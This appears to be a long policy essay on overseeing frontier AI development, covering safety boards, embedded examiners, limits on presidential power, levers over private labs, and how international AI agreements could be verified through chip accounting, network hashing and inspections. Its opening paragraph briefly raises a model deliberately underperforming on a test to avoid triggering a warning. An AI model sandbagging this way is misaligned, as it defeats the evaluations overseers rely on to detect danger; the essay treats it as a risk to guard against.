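The warning could still fail to get through. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, so that nobody had anything to report. The compliance and risk teams work inside the project, and their managers might press them to dismiss a threat as not credible. In the original CRITIC system, any official could write a warning, but only the NSA could send it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the NSA for the same job here, although it might also be one of the agencies most impatient to use the model. The project could reduce the risk that someone blocks the warning by sending the engineer's first report to the board automatically.

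The board could also be too weak to use its power. It would rely on a safety case written by people who want to resume training, so it would need its own staff and computers to check their evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government in a hurry might prefer to lower the standard than to pause.

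The most valuable feature of this design is that the AI project would have to stop if the board did not approve each stage, so a president who wanted progress would have a reason to fill empty seats. The Energy Department, by contrast, can keep running its plants when the nuclear safety board has no quorum.

### Examiners inside the companies

The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* focuses on private developers. Within six months, federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The idea comes from the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

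Independent examiners would then work inside the developers, as federal examiners do at large banks. The Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. Examiners on site could see how a lab uses a model internally, which testers who arrive shortly before a release often can't. This arrangement would suit a state-funded programme carried out by private companies. A national project would need something more like Hastings-Woodhouse's board, because the project's managers and examiners might otherwise answer to the same officials.

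A published scale would be useful even if the models were secret, because an official could tell Congress that a model had reached the second-highest level without revealing how it worked. But whoever assigns the levels could use them to limit oversight. The Energy Department used its own hazard categories to restrict the safety board's access, and an AI agency could give a model a low rating to keep examiners away.

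Inspectors who are on site may still miss a fault or fail to act on it. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and full legal power to close it. The commission suspected that reactors like this one had cracks, and its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay.

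### Can an official body resist a president in a hurry?

A president who believed the country was losing an AI race could dismiss the inspectors, leave the board empty or appoint people who shared his impatience. The dismissals of 2025 and the vacancies on the nuclear board are reasons to take this objection seriously.

The law also makes independence difficult. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't give GAO's head the power to order spending cuts, because Congress can remove him and may not control officials who carry out the law. An auditor whom the president can't fire therefore can't be given the power to stop the project. In May 2025 the Court let Trump remove members of two federal labour boards while they challenged their dismissals, reasoning that both boards probably exercised considerable executive power. A board that could stop a training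 run would probably exercise such power too, so the president may be able to fire its members easily.

Congress could solve part of this problem through the yearly funding law, which could forbid the project to spend anything on a training run above a certain size until the board had approved a safety case. If the president removed everyone on the board, nobody could give approval and the project still couldn't spend the money. Congress couldn't leave the decision to one of its own committees, because the Supreme Court struck down that kind of veto in 1983. Officials who knowingly spend money without Congress's permission commit a crime, though prosecutors seem never to have charged anyone with it.

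The president might still appoint a compliant board. Senate confirmation and staggered terms would slow this down, especially if members could stay until their successors took office. That practice has drawbacks, and Congress mostly ended it at the nuclear safety board in 2019 after bitter disputes among the board's members. An AI board should also get its clearances from an agency that isn't running the project, and have the right to report its findings directly to Congress.

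These arrangements might delay a determined president by months, but probably not by years without support in Congress. They would work better against more ordinary failures, such as the workers' ignorance at Oak Ridge and the long delay in replacing unsafe bombs. An inspector who had full access and could report directly to Congress could have exposed both problems without defying a president.

### What can still reach a lab without revenue

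Most of these officials have little authority over a conviction-funded lab that takes no government money. Congress can question its founder but can't cut its funding. The lab still needs chips, data centres and people, and whoever supplies them can set conditions.

Few companies can supply enough advanced chips. Nvidia could refuse to send Safe Superintelligence more of them until the lab published a safety framework, but Nvidia is also one of its investors. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might instead use the Defense Production Act to reserve computing power for a government project, which would prevent private labs from doing large training runs, although lawyers disagree about whether this would be legal. Restricting new chips would not affect those a lab already owns.

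A cloud company can act faster, because it owns the computers and can switch off a customer's access. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft hadn't discovered this itself, partly because it respects customers' privacy. The unit reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the story. A lab could also move its work elsewhere unless the main cloud companies agreed on common rules, and a lab with its own data centre wouldn't need a cloud company at all.

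Employees know more than any supplier and can refuse to work. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Other companies took over the work. At OpenAI in 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse, and that was enough to bring Altman back. Scattered departures, like those of xAI's co-founders, have much less effect. A lab's staff would need to act together, before the founder could replace most of them with AI.

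## Does state control make international agreement easier or harder?

Foreign governments could also restrain a state-run AI programme by agreeing with the state that owns it to limit what both sides build. A leader can stop a state-owned programme far more easily than one owned by half a dozen companies. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. He needed no new law and no company's consent, and the Army had destroyed its stockpiles by 1973. A president who promised China in 2026 to limit AI training would probably need an act of Congress or the agreement of every leading lab to keep the promise.

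But state control also gives each side more to hide. A company mostly worries that an inspector will steal its model weights or training methods. An army also worries that the inspector will learn where its computers are and what they would do in a war. A government that can classify a building and pay for it from a secret budget gives its rivals good reason to suspect hidden work. Even after Nixon ordered the destruction of US toxin weapons, the CIA kept about 11 grams of a deadly shellfish toxin, as senators revealed in 1975.

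### What would inspectors have to check?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes the task simply in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Governments would need to know where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this down into four checks:

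- The models at declared sites came from the computations that the state reported.
- Those models have the properties the agreement requires, such as a low enough score on a test of weapons knowledge.
- Known data centres did nothing besides the declared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips.

Chips are the easiest place to start because people can count them. Frontier training also needs large numbers of them. A United Nations (2025) brief estimates that the computing power used for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade.

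Even a small gap in a country's records of chip use could leave room for a large training run. Suppose a country has 2 million chips like Nvidia's H100, and its records account for 95% of their work. The other 5% equals the output of 100,000 chips, which could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If the records account for 99.9%, the same run on the remaining 0.1% would take about four years.

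Power meters help close such gaps. A hundred thousand of these chips use roughly 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes do, so it is hard for an owner to hide much unreported work from a meter. But a meter reading alone doesn't reliably show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

Hidden sites are the hardest problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that a state can easily show inspectors a declared data centre but can't easily prove that no undeclared one exists. Other states would have to rely mostly on satellites, spies and records of chip sales to detect hidden sites. Baker and colleagues add interviews and whistleblower programmes, which governments could start soon because they need no new technology. These would work less well in a secret state programme, whose staff could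 go to prison for talking to a foreign inspector unless the agreement made that legal.

### How to inspect a data centre without seeing the model

Some AI chips already have security features that can record what they compute, but China cannot be sure that an American-designed chip works as claimed. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

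Researchers have therefore turned to simpler devices outside the chip. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from June 2026, describes a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables calculate a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data were.
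2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some records at random, and the owner feeds the original data into a sealed computer inside the facility.
4. That computer checks the data against the hashes and repeats the calculations. It releases only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work used a permitted model.

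Random checks can catch a cheat even when inspectors examine few records. If they check 1% of all records and a forbidden project leaves 300, the chance of missing every one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Cankaya assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to get away with it, so checks work if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. They could meet that condition when the gain is modest. But if a government thinks it would win permanent military superiority, perhaps no penalty is large enough.

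A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a faulty memory chip, so the two sides would need a procedure for investigating mismatches before either accused the other of breaking the agreement.

Military data centres need extra protection. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine a data centre built into containers and attach monitoring equipment, then let the army move the data centre to an undisclosed place. For the most sensitive checks, they also propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. Nobody has built either for an AI agreement.

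### How far has the research got?

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | At once | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
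| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Progress since then has mostly been in designs and small trials. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., April 2026) proposed hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network devices with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing similar tools against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures too. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has an incentive to be optimistic, and its pilot is far smaller than a site with hundreds of thousands of chips.

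A more ambitious method would let a lab prove mathematically how it trained a model while keeping the model's design secret. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%, and that purpose-built chips would take six to ten years. But the paper lists 13 unsolved problems, and its method covers only the pre-training of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every word. That excludes DeepSeek's main models, among others, which use only some of their weights for each word.

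"Pacing the Frontier", which lab employees signed in July 2026, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI deliberately, Fortune reported. Sam Altman has discussed building such tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Testing whether the existing designs work in a full-sized data centre would take very little of either government's money.

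### Missiles and germs

Nuclear treaties are the most encouraging precedent, though even they began with a failure to agree on inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and Moscow saw inspectors as possible spies. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

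By 1987 the two countries could agree on much more. Under a treaty banning a class of missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. The factory still made a permitted missile that looked similar to a banned one, so the inspectors measured and X-rayed containers leaving the factory, without entering the production halls. Later treaties let the host cover warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. The AI proposals use the same idea of checking one narrow fact and hiding the rest.

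Iraq shows how inspectors can miss a hidden programme. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government was enriching uranium at sites it hadn't declared. The agency uncovered this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Saddam Hussein then obstructed a tougher set of UN inspectors, partly because he feared they would expose his personal security arrangements. He had some reason to fear this, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on him.

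The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Harack and colleagues explain that the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously, and that inspectors might have learned biotechnology companies' trade secrets. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made real medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. Moscow didn't admit to it even after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, and Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

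Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. The United States had kept Nixon's promise for two decades without convincing the Soviet officials it most needed to convince.

For inspectors, AI resembles missiles in some ways and germs in others. A large data centre is as easy to see from above as a missile silo, and only a few companies can make its chips. But the same data centre can be used to run a chatbot or plan an attack, just as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax. A finished model, like a germ culture, fits in a suitcase and can quickly be multiplied into thousands of copies, so inspectors have to catch a forbidden training run before it ends.

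State control would probably make agreements on AI harder to verify, more like agreements on biological weapons. Commercial labs announce their big data centres, and their landlords and power companies know about them. A military programme might put its AI chips on a base beside other secret equipment, where no government would welcome an inspector. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep the chips away from such equipment, which is cheap if planners do it before construction and very expensive afterwards.

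Better monitoring won't necessarily solve the problem. Daley argues that AI can extract secrets from harmless-looking records, such as how often a lab runs experiments or how fast a country could mobilise its chips. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival with more doubts. Opponents of the agreement can then use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks. A limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms and longer reasoning can make a model more dangerous without a larger training run.

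Daley analyses a weaker deal, in which the two countries would tell each other before starting any very large training run and let each other monitor it. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1988 about test launches of long-range missiles. Such a deal would reduce surprise without stopping either country, so even two governments that insisted on continuing might accept it, unless the one in front expected its lead to become permanent.

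### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed institutions based on control of computing power in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The NPT is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Institution | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Require risk assessments, approval before training or release, and reports on data-centre use | A government may exempt its own programme |
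| International AI agency | Monitor national regulators and bring their rules into line | The strongest states may refuse inspections |
| Agreement on chips | Deny advanced chips to countries without approved regulation | China is learning to make its own |
| US-led allied partnership | Train frontier models jointly with companies | China may see it as a bid for dominance |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect countries such as Brazil and Japan carefully but miss the American and Chinese military programmes, the two most likely to cause a catastrophe.

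The agreement on chips would offer China a valuable reward, access to the advanced chips it is short of. But the offer loses value as China's factories improve, and Beijing might not trust a reward that Washington could withdraw. The partnership with allies would give them a say in how the United States built its most powerful models, but it would do little to reassure anyone outside it.

### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

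In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to restrain each other mainly by threats, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence for itself, others would sabotage the attempt, and fear of this should stop anyone from trying. Rivals could begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them.

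Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these threats less dangerous by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspections. They expect a treaty alone to fail because each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. If they are right, a single national project is especially exposed, because a rival would have one obvious target and little doubt about who is responsible.

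A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A nervous government might attack a project over a routine upgrade, or wait until a dangerous model was finished. Large training runs also fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a government could mistake a failure for sabotage and retaliate. A mistaken attack or retaliation could start a war between nuclear powers.

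An attack may also lead a state to continue the work in secret instead of ending it. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit far more money and staff to a secret weapons programme, which inspectors later missed. An AI system would be easier to rebuild than a reactor if its owner had kept copies of the weights elsewhere.

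Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent superiority. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so they should make the threats as stable as possible. That is a good argument for hotlines, remote data centres and inspections, which would also be useful under a treaty. It is a weaker argument for relying on sabotage, because a government can't deter a project it hasn't detected.

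### What have governments accepted so far?

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because both governments own their nuclear weapons and had no company to persuade. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. The statement included no inspections, so one government might never know if the other broke it.

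Autonomous weapons have been much harder to agree on, although governments control these too. Governments began discussing them at a UN arms conference in Geneva in 2014. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States wanted a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty there. Compliance with even a binding text would be hard to verify, because an army can change a drone's software in minutes and won't let a rival inspect it.

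The United States and China have moved just as cautiously on AI in general. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* quoted Trump as saying they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reported that China's foreign ministry later confirmed the two governments had agreed to begin a dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced this as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

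Officials then planned a first meeting for September, before Xi's visit to the United States, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the two sides to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Quartz (2026) reported that in July the two governments had not yet chosen a place, an agenda or their delegations. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead.

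Bessent wanted the talks to help keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. This is a promising subject because neither government has to give up anything it wants. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to exchanging technical advice, at least until the two sides trust each other more. They warn that an earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats and political officials. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for modest limits on both countries' AI.

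Technical talks could prepare for such limits without committing anyone to them. An international group of seismologists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1996 test ban treaty drew on their work. AI is moving too fast for a 20-year trial, but American and Chinese engineers could soon test network devices together on an ordinary commercial rack. They should do this while companies still own most of the racks, because an army would be much less likely to lend one.
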